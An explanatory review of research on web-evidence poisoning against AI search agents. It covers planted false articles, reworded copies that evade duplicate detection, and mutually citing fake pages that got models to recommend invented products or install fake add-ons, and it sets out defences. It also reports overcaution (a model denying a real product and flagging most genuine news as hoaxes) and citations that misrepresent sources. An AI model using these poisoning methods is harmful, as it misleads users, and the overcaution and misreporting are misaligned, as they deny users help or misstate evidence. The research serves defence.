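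The agents could search and open articles for up to 100 rounds. In the adversarial condition, the researchers placed one false article, written for the question being asked, at the top of the first search's results. All the true articles were still available. Each model answered every question ten times in each condition.

| | Correct without the false article | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
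| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |
| o4-mini | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| o1-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| People (small sample) | 98% | 93% |

One question was about the maximum penalty under an invented law on AI agents. At least four articles gave the true figure, $2.5 million. The one false article gave $8.7 million, cited a non-existent review and called the true figure a common mistake. GPT-4o read only the false article and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. In some runs, GPT-5 read five or six articles, including true ones, and still answered $8.7 million.

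The false article barely changed how much the agents searched. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 tool calls without it and 6.61 with it. The models also stayed highly confident when they were wrong.

In this test, silence should have been strong evidence, because other articles backed up the true claims, so *c* was close to 1. On the live web, many true claims have only one source, so an agent that rejected every single-source claim would raise many false alarms.

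The human result mainly shows that the questions were answerable, and the researchers present it as a check of that rather than as a broad comparison of people and models. It comes from 50 questions in one of the four worlds. People used the same search tool as the agents and didn't know which condition they were in. But they answered each question in both conditions, so anyone who saw a question twice might have remembered the answer. Also, 93% of 50 isn't a whole number, which suggests that the researchers left out some detail of the scoring.

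All six models were OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025, so the results are a poor guide to current models. The two smallest failed almost every question even without the false article, which suggests that they couldn't do the task at all.

The prompt was short and plain, with no procedure for checking sources, but it included a warning that some articles might be fabricated and an instruction to cross-reference. The people received a similar warning, so a lack of warning can't explain the gap. A more detailed procedure might have helped the agents, but Shah and Ozgur didn't test one.

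The scores also measure whether agents answered correctly, not whether they flagged the false article. An agent that recognised the false article but gave up or made an unrelated mistake still counted as wrong.

### Many reports, one origin

An agent that looks for a second source can still go wrong if that source is a copy of the first. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 for near-copies and found that 18.9% had one at another outlet. The true share was probably higher, because the sample contained only about 28% of the collection and many copies must have been outside it.

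They labelled 150 of the matching pairs by the reason for the match:

- 52 were the same news-agency story.
- 40 came from outlets with the same owner.
- 22 were syndicated, meaning that one outlet had licensed the article to others.
- 8 reproduced the same press release.
- 1 was an article that another outlet had republished.
- 27 were errors, in which different stories shared standard text such as a login notice.

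None of this copying is dishonest, but a claim in ten papers that all printed one agency story still has only one source.

Shared wording is the easiest sign to check. The researchers' program split each article into overlapping five-word sequences and measured the share that two articles had in common. It matched 92% of reprints to their originals, even after the researchers had removed the agency's name, the first line and the last 30% of the text. But it matched none of the 200 articles that they had AI models reword. A deceiver who asked a chatbot for three versions of the Ulvexa story would easily evade the program.

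A better way to check reworded articles is to look at what each one adds. Metales and colleagues measured the share of people, places and organisations in a report that were missing from an earlier one. An independent report usually has some new ones, because its reporter has talked to different people. This test separated AI rewrites from independent reports almost perfectly, but it detected the dependence in only 17% of ordinary news articles derived from a common source.

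When the wording doesn't suggest a hoax, a model can still trace the reports to their origin, as a fact-checker would with the two Ulvexa blogs. But sometimes the citations form a loop, as when a blog repeats a hoax, another site cites the blog, and a later version of the hoax cites that site as confirmation. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, built a small simulated web in which such loops could form. In each trial, one AI agent promoted an invented claim to five others, in messages and in articles they could find by searching. Any agent that accepted the claim then published an article supporting it, which the others could also find.

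With no messages or search results, Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 0.2% of the claims, Claude Opus 5 accepted 0.6% and GPT-5.5 accepted 2.6%. After ten rounds of messages and searches, the averages were 35%, 40% and 50%. The loop in which agents accepted claims and then published them wasn't the main cause of the increase, because acceptance also stayed high when those agents couldn't publish.

In experiments with two small open models, Yu and colleagues also made the deceiving agent stop halfway through. Acceptance changed by less than one percentage point over the next five rounds. The deceiver's earlier articles stayed online, so the experiment doesn't show whether deleting them would have helped.

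### Why counting sources fails

If several reports share some of their errors, they are worth fewer independent reports than their number suggests. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, give a standard formula for combining numerical estimates whose errors follow a normal distribution. If *k* sources are equally accurate and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, then:

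equivalent number of independent sources = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *ρ*)

Ten sources with a correlation of 0.5 count as only 1.8 independent sources, and even a thousand would count as fewer than two. Ten sources count as one if their correlation is 1, because they are all copies, and as ten if it is 0.

Yes-or-no claims follow a different formula but a similar pattern. Shao and colleagues calculated the exact value of three agreeing reports from one source, each right 65% of the time. The three reports were worth 3 independent ones when their errors were unrelated, 1.7 at a correlation of 0.3, 1.3 at a correlation of 0.6, and 1 when they were copies. Three independent reports of this kind multiply the odds that a claim is true by 6.4, compared with 1.9 for three copies.

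Telling a model to count each source once, to guard against repetition, can make its answers less accurate even if it already judges sources well. When Shao and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol this instruction, both followed it exactly. But when the three reports erred independently, this moved their answers further from the correct probability, because they disregarded two useful reports. Claude Haiku 5.5 did worse with the instruction when the reports were independent and better when they were copies.

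The models in that test also had an advantage, because the prompt specified which reports shared a source and how strongly they were related. On the web, a model has to find this out for itself.

Metales and colleagues tested how four models react to copies when the models aren't told the answer. They showed the models false claims about invented people, with one or more reports from invented outlets, and asked whether each claim was true.

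| False claims accepted | One report | Three identical copies | Three differently worded reports | Three copies, with a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| Phi-4 | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

The two small models, Llama and Phi-4, were far more likely to accept a claim when given identical copies of one report. Gemini 2.5 Pro was much less affected by copies, and with the note it accepted none of the claims. But it accepted every claim that came in three different wordings.

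Many other models also seem to notice literal repetition. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models strongly discounted exact repeats of a message. This helps, but a deceiver can get around it just by varying the wording.

Removing copies before the model sees them helps more. In a larger test with real articles, showing Phi-4 one report from each detected group cut the share of copied lies it accepted from about 60% to 9%. The share was 14% for AI rewrites and 34% for rewrites with invented extra details. Phi-4's acceptance of true claims also fell, by 2.4 percentage points. Metales and colleagues have no solution for deceivers who write separate articles in support of the same lie.

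People have already used such false support on the live web. In March 2026, a Chinese television investigation tested it with a nonexistent fitness tracker called Apollo-9. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that fabricated expert reviews, rankings and customer testimonials were enough to get several chatbots to list it among their top choices. Anyone who checked the product by counting those pages would have found many that agreed.

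### Thirteen models and 44 questions

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) measures how false agreement affects recommendations. Its test, SearchGEO, has 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, such as which supplements might help with diabetes. The researchers saved real Google results for each question and replaced one or three of them with pages promoting an invented product or service. Searches on closely related topics also returned these pages, while searches on less related topics returned only genuine results.

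They tried six kinds of deception, for a total of 264 cases per model. A deception succeeded if the answer recommended the invented product, even with a caution such as "consult your doctor". The table gives the overall success rate and the rates for the three most effective kinds.

| Model | All six kinds | One authoritative-looking page | Three pages that agree | Three pages that cite one another |
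|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.8% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 6.4% | 7% | 9% | 23% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 7.2% | 9% | 2% | 30% |
| Grok 4.3 | 7.6% | 7% | 9% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.1% | 11% | 9% | 32% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% | 18% | 27% | 30% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 14.4% | 14% | 30% | 41% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% | 25% | 30% | 46% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 23% | 34% | 61% |
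| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2% | 18% | 52% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.8% | 25% | 46% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 27% | 73% | 66% |

Text hidden from human readers, and search snippets that didn't match their pages, rarely worked. Most models were much more vulnerable to pages that looked like ordinary evidence. Pages that cited one another were usually the most effective, even though the citations showed that the pages weren't independent.

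To find out what made agreement so persuasive, the researchers varied the number of planted pages shown to Gemini 3 Flash. The success rate was 39% with one source, 55% with two different sources that agreed, and 77% with three. Repeating a single source made almost no difference. It also made little difference whether the three agreeing pages were near the top or the bottom of the results.

A model can reasonably trust a claim more when three separate sources support it, but it is a mistake to assume that sources are separate because they have different names and styles. The pages themselves give little reason to doubt that they are separate, so the model would need to check other sites (lateral reading) to find out whether the publishers exist.

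More searching didn't guarantee better answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 2.3 searches per question and GPT-5.4 mini 1.4, while DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 4.9 and accepted more false recommendations than either. GPT-5.4 mini may have relied on information from its training about established products. Claude often came closer to flagging a hoax, noting that the planted pages looked coordinated and answering from the other pages.

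Chen and colleagues then added a defensive prompt to three of the more vulnerable models. The prompt ranked types of evidence, required two or three independent sources for a claim, and told the model to treat web pages as potentially hostile. The attacks' overall success rate fell from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1% to 12.9% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, and from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax M2.7. The prompt helped all three models against three agreeing pages, but Gemini was still fooled 55% of the time, perhaps because the planted pages seemed to meet the requirement for independent sources. Gemini did no better than before against pages that cited one another.

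The researchers also ran the same models inside OpenClaw, an open-source program for personal AI agents, with its standard instructions. This lowered the rate for DeepSeek and MiniMax but raised it for Gemini, from 31.4% to 34.1%. With one authoritative-looking page, Gemini's rate rose from 27% to 59%. A safety measure that works for one model may therefore fail for another.

### Rejecting the real along with the fake

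A model could score 0.0% on SearchGEO by distrusting everything unfamiliar. Chen and colleagues checked for this in a small extra test of ten questions about add-ons that give the OpenClaw agent new abilities, such as booking travel. They asked each question once with only genuine search results and once with three planted pages promoting an invented add-on.

With genuine results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 denied that OpenClaw or its add-ons were real in 8 of 10 cases, and it didn't give a useful answer in any of them. GPT-5.4 mini gave a sensible answer every time. With the planted pages, Claude rejected all ten invented add-ons, but GPT-5.4 mini accepted all ten and gave the command to install them.

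Claude's refusals were nearly useless as a warning here. It refused in all 10 cases with planted pages, but it also denied the real product in 8 of 10 cases without them, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.25. GPT-5.4 mini raised no alarms in either condition, so the lack of a warning from it was not evidence that a page was genuine.

The researchers found the same weakness in GPT-5.4 mini when they tried planted pages on three agent platforms. It accepted 17 of 18 invented add-ons, the newer GPT-5.5 accepted 16, and Claude accepted none.

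Claude's false alarms seem to have been narrower. It raised none in 3 genuine cases about another agent platform or 8 about other developer tools. When the researchers changed 4 of the OpenClaw tasks so the agent would only read information, such as flight prices, Claude stopped denying that the product was real, though it still rarely gave a useful answer. This suggests the risk of the action influenced its verdict. All these samples are small, and the researchers didn't measure false rejections on the 44 main questions.

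### Why the results differ so much

A single false article removed most of GPT-5's accuracy in Shah and Ozgur's test, while several models in SearchGEO resisted three planted pages at once. The two tests used different models, but also different tasks. Shah and Ozgur's agents had to find one exact fact in an invented world, and any other answer was wrong. SearchGEO's models could name any established product from their training, and they passed if they didn't recommend the fake one. Many may have passed without treating the planted pages as suspect.

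A third test allows a more direct comparison because it includes Claude Sonnet 4.6. In *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, Luo and Chen (2026) gave 12 models ten fixed web pages for each of 225 product questions, mostly in Chinese. In the top three pages, they replaced a real brand's name with a fake one and changed nothing else. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the fake brand in 49.8% of cases, compared with 0.0% in SearchGEO.

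In Luo and Chen's test, Claude couldn't search further, and the pages were genuine apart from the brand name. Little in them looked coordinated. When they instead replaced whole pages with invented reviews, most models did worse, but Claude recommended fewer fakes. This fits the SearchGEO result, in which Claude often recognised fabricated pages as suspicious.

Prior knowledge also made a large difference. Claude recommended the fake in 20% of questions about phones and computers but in all 15 questions about restaurants. The averages across the 12 models were 23% and 82%. Models' training data covers the main phone makers, but a restaurant missing from that data could easily be real. Ulvexa is more like the restaurants in this respect, and the average for supplements was 60%.

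In one test, a single planted page fooled the two most vulnerable models in 27% of cases when it came first, but had little effect in lower positions. In SearchGEO, position mattered little when three pages agreed. Agreement among false pages may make up for a poor ranking, although the two tests used different models.

Luo and Chen also tried two filters that required agreement before accepting a recommendation. These reduced the number of fakes but also removed between 52% and 79% of the legitimate recommendations. A rule that rejects anything without wide support also rejects legitimate newcomers that haven't gained it yet.

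Models newer than Claude Sonnet 4.6 still have the problem. Bi and colleagues tested ten models that could search a collection of 72,039 real web pages and open the results. They added pages for invented brands and presented the same false claim on its own, inside an ordinary-looking guide or review, or with apparent corroboration such as ratings and reports. The table shows how often three of the models recommended an invented brand after seeing it. The second figure in each cell is the rate when the prompt warned about unfamiliar brands and false corroboration.

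| | Bare claim | Ordinary-looking guide or review | Apparent corroboration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30%, then 17% | 39%, then 20% | 52%, then 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33%, then 33% | 48%, then 49% | 47%, then 43% |
| Kimi K3 | 38%, then 11% | 32%, then 24% | 36%, then 19% |

The researchers also had a judge model score, from 0 to 2, how well each agent recognised unreliable or falsely independent evidence. With the ordinary prompt, the average across the ten models fell from 1.02 for bare claims to 0.33 for claims that the deceiver had made to look corroborated.

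With the warning prompt, all ten models gave somewhat less useful answers, and they used about a quarter more text on average. They also checked brands more often, but still in a small share of runs. Bi and colleagues counted a check only if the agent searched for independent evidence about the brand and then opened a new page from a genuine source. Among runs in which agents saw an invented brand, the share with such a check rose from about 2% with the ordinary prompt to 17% with the warning.

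In 23 of the runs with the warning, an agent had visibly started to treat an invented brand as a real option before it made such a check, and it dropped the brand in 17 of them. The sample is small and probably unrepresentative, but it suggests that looking for independent evidence often works when an agent does it.

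## Doubting a source and using it anyway

A model that has good reason to doubt a page may still fail to act on that doubt in its answer. For example, it might note in its reasoning that the Child Nutrition Institute looks unreliable, and then tell the parent that a hospital trial found Ulvexa safe. Researchers have measured this gap by comparing how models rate a source with how much they rely on it.

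### The SMeL Test

*The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) checked whether models could disregard bad sources when told to. (SMeL is short for Synthetic Media Literacy.) GPT-4o wrote documents in the style of seven sources, listed here in roughly descending order of trustworthiness: Encyclopaedia Britannica, the *New York Times*, Wikipedia, Reddit, the anonymous forum 4chan, a fan fiction site, and rambling, conspiratorial text with no named source. The documents described invented government agencies, crimes and disasters, so a model couldn't answer from memory.

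Each model had three tasks:

1. Answer a factual question when the only relevant document came from 4chan, fan fiction or an unknown source. The correct response was "I don't know".
2. Answer a question when a good document and a worse one gave slightly different figures.
3. Write a factual summary from a good document and a worse one, leaving out anything that appeared only in the worse one.

The researchers mixed in random web pages as filler. In every prompt, they instructed the model to "evaluate the quality of sources and discard those that are less trustworthy". The table gives error rates for documents from the unknown source, which they paired with Britannica in the second and third tasks.

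| Model | Unknown source alone | Unknown source contradicts Britannica | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 2.7% | 8.0% |
| o3 | 100% | 1.8% | 42.2% |
| o4-mini | 99.7% | 2.7% | 26.8% |
| o3-mini | 99.7% | 3.2% | 17.0% |
| GPT-4o | 99.3% | 11.2% | 20.5% |
| Claude 3.7, without reasoning | 83.2% | 14.0% | 32.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100% | 15.7% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.2% | 32.5% | 40.2% |

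When the only source was bad, every model's error rate was above 35%, and most models answered almost every time. Gemini did best, but it answered 71.3% of the questions whose only source was fan fiction. The models did far better when a good source contradicted the bad one. All of them could correctly identify the better sources, but they seldom withheld an answer because their only source was bad.

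Ahdritz and Kleiman report that reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, did better on all three tasks. Their advantage was clear when two sources conflicted, where the four reasoning models (the first four in the table) made errors in at most 3.2% of the Britannica cases, compared with 11% or more for the others. But when the models had just the bad source, only Gemini did clearly better, and o3 wrote worse summaries than GPT-4o. Larger models in the same family weren't consistently better than smaller ones.

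Sometimes a model doubts a source early in its reasoning and later drops the doubt. While planning one summary, Gemini noted that fan fiction was "not a factual source" and needed corroboration. It then wrote that the agency might run a "Climate Resilience Grant Program", which only the fan fiction mentioned.

The researchers repeated the second task with 413 pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site, after inserting contradictory details, such as different colours for someone's shirt. Gemini's error rate was 24%, but most of its errors were "I don't know" answers. When the researchers asked it to explain, it typically rated the Reuters article as more trustworthy, yet it hadn't used that judgement to choose between the contradictory details.

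The test is a harsh measure of how models would treat a hoax. The prompts for the first two tasks allowed only an answer or "I don't know", so a model couldn't give the figure and warn that it came from an anonymous forum. The phrase "less trustworthy" also implies a comparison, but the first task offered no better source on the subject. The newest models tested date from April 2025, and nobody seems to have published results for later ones, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current models. However, experiments from 2026 have found similar gaps.

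### Judging a source and applying the judgement

A model could rely too much on a bad source because it misjudges the source or because it doesn't apply its judgement. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tried to separate these failures in 13 models, the newest being GPT-5. They asked each model questions with numerical answers, such as Angola's teacher-to-pupil ratio in 1984. After the model answered, they told it what figure a certain news site gave and asked again. That figure was the true value multiplied by a third, a half, one, two or three.

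When two sites give the same figure, a model should change its answer more for the more reliable site. The models did so only 51% or 52% of the time, barely better than chance. A site's popularity influenced them about twice as much as its reliability, though both effects were small. Newer and larger models were better at resisting figures that would have made their answers worse, but no better at taking the source into account.

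The researchers then had the models rate each site before answering again. The models' ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with experts' ratings, so the models' judgement was mediocre. The correlation between a model's ratings and how far it moved its answers was 0.46, so it applied even that judgement only loosely. Even an ideal model wouldn't reach 1 on this second correlation, because the size of a change also depends on how far the new figure is from the old one.

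A model can recognise the better source with almost no effect on its choices. In *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), three Qwen models with 27 billion parameters identified the source with the better record 99% to 100% of the time, yet swapping the sources' records changed their choices by at most 4 percentage points. Other models were about as good at identifying the better source, and this influenced their choices much more, so the gap between recognising a better source and relying on it isn't inevitable.

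Models also differ widely in how they respond to a source's stated reliability. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) measured how often three models adopted a wrong answer from a source that the prompt described as right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. Gemma adopted 1.3% of the wrong answers at the lowest stated reliability and 58.6% at the highest. Claude's rate rose from 2.6% to 20.3%, while GPT's barely changed, from 7.4% to 9.6%. Adopting wrong answers from a source described as 90% reliable doesn't count against a model, since trusting such a source can be reasonable.

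*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) tested two reasoning models on questions with four options, after showing them a prediction from a source described as right 25% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Both models moved towards the predicted answer, even when told that the source was never right, which should have ruled that answer out.

A model may also notice a specific flaw in a source and rely on it anyway. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated a company's customer retention from a workplace chat. Most sources pointed to about 82%, but an analyst claimed 49%, with a margin of error far too small for the number of customers studied. Sonnet called the margin "suspicious", then gave the analyst's figure significant weight and estimated 52% to 55%. Three Claude models questioned such margins in 15% to 29% of the retention cases, and still endorsed the source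 in 48% to 77% of those.

### Does a search result carry extra authority?

Search results usually reach a model as a tool result, a message containing the output of a program that the model has called. If this format made a claim more convincing, a hoax would gain credibility just by arriving through a search. Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, tested whether it does with Claude Opus 5. He asked Claude for the colour code of an invented item and let it choose one of three codes or abstain. Claude saw a record that named a code, but had no way of knowing whether it was right.

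When the record was a tool result, Claude gave the false code in 14 of 24 conversations. When Bronder repeated the experiment four days later, Claude gave it in 7 of 24. Claude never gave the code when it came instead from an earlier message on Claude's side of the conversation. This seemed to suggest that tool results carry more authority than those messages.

A fairer comparison removed the difference between tool results and plain text. Bronder told Claude to inspect two records, one in each format, and varied which of them named the item. Claude gave the false code in 57 of 60 conversations when it was in the tool result and in all 60 when it was in plain text. Claude therefore didn't need the tool format to adopt a false claim. The experiment can't show that the format never matters, because the plain-text rate was already at the maximum. Claude may also have been following instructions,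 since nothing in the conversation contradicted the record.

In the first experiment, Bronder also added a note to the tool result that nobody had checked the record. Claude gave the recorded code, right or wrong, in 18 of 36 conversations with the note and 25 of 36 without it. The difference could be due to chance. If the effect was real, the note also made Claude more cautious about correct codes, because Claude had no way to tell them from false ones.

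Claude did much better when it could check. In a separate run, Bronder gave it a tool that always returned the correct code, and Claude used the tool in all 144 conversations and never gave a false code. Checking was easy, and Bronder invited it in the prompt. A search for Ulvexa takes longer and may find nothing. The agents that Bi and colleagues tested seldom looked for independent evidence about an invented brand, even after a warning.

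### Citations that don't support the answer

The links in an answer are an unreliable guide to which sources a model relied on. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) asked ten models with web search 11,200 real questions from the Stack Exchange forums. They fetched the cited pages and had GPT-4o mini assess 761,495 citations. Its classifications agreed well with those of human annotators.

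In 30.6% of the citations, the model's sentence distorted the cited page or had no support in it. In 27.1%, the type of source was unsuitable for the subject, such as a personal blog for a medical question. The rate of unsuitable sources was nearly twice as high for medical, financial and similar high-stakes questions as for others. Depending on the model, 71% to 96% of answers had at least one citation that had one of these problems or linked to a page whose purpose didn't suit the question.

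The models that chose better sources tended to represent them less faithfully. GPT-5 chose an unsuitable source in only 8.0% of its citations, but its sentence failed to match the cited page in 42.3%. For Claude Haiku, the rates were 30.1% and 12.3%. When a sentence doesn't match its cited page, the model must have made it up or taken it from somewhere else, such as its training or another search result. A link to a hospital's website is therefore weak evidence that the claim beside it came from the hospital.

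The company behind a model accounted for 88% to 96% of the variation in citation quality. Seo and colleagues attribute this largely to the companies' search systems, but models from the same company also tend to have similar training, which could explain some of the variation. Reasoning cut the rate at which Perplexity's model misrepresented its sources from 34.1% to 18.0%, but hardly changed the kinds of source it cited.

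The researchers could retrieve only 58% of the cited addresses, and forums often blocked access, so the true share of unsuitable sources may be higher. They also judged suitability by the type of source, so a hoax that looked like a research institute's website could count as suitable.

### Why models might not act on their doubts

Developers train models to use the documents they receive, since a model that ignored them would be useless for search. If this training is too strong, a model will use a bad document when it has nothing better, as most did in the SMeL Test. Ahdritz and Kleiman also point to early training, when models read text without labels showing its source and seldom see several documents on one subject together. Models therefore get little practice in comparing sources.

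Models don't always copy a source blindly. GPT-5 kept 92% of its correct answers when Ashkinaze and colleagues gave it a conflicting figure. Models seem to rely more on a bad source when they have no answer of their own, as would be the case with Ulvexa.

Training may also reward models too little for abstaining, and tests often do the same. The SMeL Test's second task counted "I don't know" as an error, so the caution that helped Gemini with a single bad source hurt its score when sources conflicted. Gemini was marked wrong in 29.3% of cases where Wikipedia and Reddit disagreed, compared with 3.5% for o3. But in Bronder's first experiment, Claude Opus 5 abstained every time neither record named the item, which left it with no evidence at all. None of these experiments varied the reward in training, so the evidence for this explanation is indirect.

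The wording of the task also matters. The models in *Trust, but Don't Verify* questioned fabricated statistics far more often when the prompt asked for a review. A parent who asks whether Ulvexa is safe wants an answer, and probably hasn't thought to ask whether the institute exists. But the SMeL prompts did ask models to evaluate their sources, so a general instruction to check isn't enough.

Some models may also lose track of their doubts about a source while they write, as Gemini did with the grant programme. Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest that better instruction-following over long texts might directly improve SMeL scores.

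### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

The Model Spec is OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes its central idea as a chain of command for resolving conflicts between instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Under the 2024 draft, quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, models should treat instructions inside tool outputs as information and not obey them. The February 2025 version puts untrusted text at the bottom of the chain, as the blogger thezvi explains in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*.

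These rules address hidden instructions, so a model could follow them perfectly and still treat the Ulvexa page as true. The 2025 version also has a rule headed "Express uncertainty", which is more relevant to a claim with one doubtful source.

OpenAI tests whether its models follow the Model Spec with short conversations, some of which can include tool messages. Each conversation comes with a short description of what counts as compliance, according to OpenAI's alignment blog. The same format would suit a test of hoax flagging, with a hoax article planted in the tool message and a requirement that the model warn the user.

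Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) gives weighing search results of differing reliability as an example of a subject on which the company might issue more specific guidelines. According to Anthropic's summary of the constitution, such guidelines often contain detailed knowledge or context that Claude lacks by default. For a new hoax site, the most useful guideline would probably be a procedure for checking, because nobody could have listed the site in advance.

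### Weighting sources by reliability

Asking a model to rate a source before using it takes little effort and helps a little. In Ashkinaze and colleagues' experiment, the correlation between a site's reliability and how far the models moved their answers rose from about 0.03 to 0.09 with this step. Another prompt told models to weight new evidence in proportion to the source's reliability. This also improved their use of sources, but they moved their answers too far overall and abandoned more correct ones.

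Prompts that encourage doubt can also reduce trust in good evidence. SearchGEO's defence prompts had mixed results too, helping some models and leaving others easy to fool. *Trust, but Don't Verify* measured reliance on a suspect source on a scale from 0, where the model's estimate matched the other sources, to 1, where it matched the suspect one. The table shows how two models' reliance changed when the prompt included an instruction to verify the statistics.

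| | Impossible statistics | Valid statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67, then 0.43 | 0.68, then 0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64, then 0.49 | 0.72, then 0.55 |

Sonnet lost about as much trust in the valid statistics as in the impossible ones. The researchers conclude that no prompt produced selective doubt in any model, though Opus came fairly close. A vaguer prompt to evaluate all sources critically had no meaningful effect.

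A developer can instead weight sources before the model sees them. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) does this for health questions by scoring each document as follows:

score = similarity to the question × reliability of the source type

The reliability values include 0.95 for peer-reviewed research, 0.90 for government sources, 0.70 for reports from organisations, 0.50 for blogs and 0.35 for unknown sources. The researchers chose these values themselves and don't claim they are the best. The system first retrieves three times as many documents as it needs, so that a reliable page can replace a closer match from a less reliable source.

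Suppose the institute's page has a similarity of 0.9 to the parent's question, and a government page on children's supplements has a similarity of 0.6. The government page scores 0.54. If the system classes the institute as an unknown source, its page scores 0.32 and comes second. If the system classes the page as an organisation's report, based on the institute's description of itself, the page scores 0.63 and comes first. An honest company's blog about a real new supplement, also with a similarity of 0.9, would score 0.45 and rank below the government page, even if only the blog could answer the question.

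*ReliableRAG* (2026) has a model score the credibility of each document, and of individual claims extracted from it, from 0 to 10. In principle, scoring claims could help with a hoax on an otherwise accurate page, which a single score for the whole site would miss. But the scores are still a model's judgements, so they can be wrong in the same ways as any other verdict on a text.

Scores can also be based on a source's track record. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) describes a system that raises a source's score when the source contributes to answers that users confirm as correct, and lowers it when the source contributes to errors. This could work well for sources that people use often. But a site built for one hoax would have no record, and a parent who believed the answer about Ulvexa might report it as correct.

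Changes to training could address the gap more directly. Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest labelling the documents used in early training with their web addresses, which other researchers have tried in small models. Ordinary later training may not be enough, since *Trust, but Don't Verify* found that the versions it examined reinforced models' reliance on professional-sounding methods without teaching them to check the numbers. A developer could also reward a model for warning the user when its only source is bad, but would have to penalise warnings about good sources, or the model could earn the reward by warning about every source.

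## Real news mistaken for a hoax

False alarms are especially likely with recent news. Suppose a regulator recalled a contaminated children's vitamin last week. If a parent asks about the recall and the chatbot calls it a hoax, the child may keep taking the vitamin. That could do more harm than believing in the Ulvexa trial.

### Why new events look invented

A model can use its training data to reject the Three Stooges story. But without a search, it has no information about events after its knowledge cutoff (the date when its training data ends), so it has no record of either last week's recall or the Ulvexa trial. The lack of a record is equally likely whether such a recent story is real or fake (a likelihood ratio of 1), so it isn't evidence of a hoax.

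True news can seem less plausible to a model than invented news, because it may contradict the training data. If a country has changed its president since the training cutoff, an accurate article about the new president contradicts what the model learned, while an invented article about a company's fine may not contradict anything. These contradictions accumulate as a model ages, and people often use a model more than a year after its cutoff.

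A model also has to guess the current date unless the prompt or a search supplies it, and its training data biases that guess toward a time before the cutoff.

### Judging one passage at a time

Zhang and Stadie measured the problem using financial news from two-week periods between February and July 2026. They first checked that their models had no information about those periods. Without retrieval, every model answered "unknown" to questions about 20 events from 2026 but could answer four questions about earlier events.

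The researchers then had an AI model write reports of invented events involving real companies, such as a $2.5 billion fine against Disney by the US Federal Trade Commission. They kept only reports whose sentence lengths, punctuation and other measurable features resembled those of genuine news. They combined each report with four genuine passages that a search had returned for the same question, which gave 195 sets of five.

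Four models each classified every passage in isolation as fabricated or not. The prompt included the date and an instruction to judge the content rather than the dates.

| Model | Fabricated passages flagged | Genuine passages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 91.8% | 19.9% |
| GPT-5.6 | 100% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 68.1% |
| All four | 97.9% | 45.7% |

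Only GLM missed any fabricated passages, but it also raised the fewest false alarms. Claude caught every fabrication but flagged more than two thirds of the genuine news as likely hoaxes. Judging the models only by how many fabrications they caught would have led to the wrong choice for a news service.

The models did much better when the researchers told them that exactly one of the five passages was fabricated. They picked the right one in 94% of the sets, compared with 20% for guessing. So the models could usually identify the most suspicious passage, but without that hint they could not reliably judge whether a passage was suspicious enough to call fake. A model that searches the web can't be given the hint, because nobody knows how many of the results are fake.

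A model may also score lower than the 94% on other hoaxes. Each fabricated report announced an event made up to answer the question, so it may have stood out from the four ordinary passages. A program for detecting machine-written text placed about a third of these reports outside its normal range for genuine news, so their wording may also have helped the model spot them.

Lai measured far lower false-alarm rates on older news, especially for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. This fits the idea that the cutoff causes many of the false alarms, but the two studies also differed in their models, prompts and subjects.

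Even on older news, some models seem to call a claim false because they can't verify it. Lai examined the reasons DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2 gave for 85 false alarms. In 35, the models treated a claim about somebody's private life as inherently unverifiable. This was one person's reading of a convenience sample, so the share is only a rough guide.

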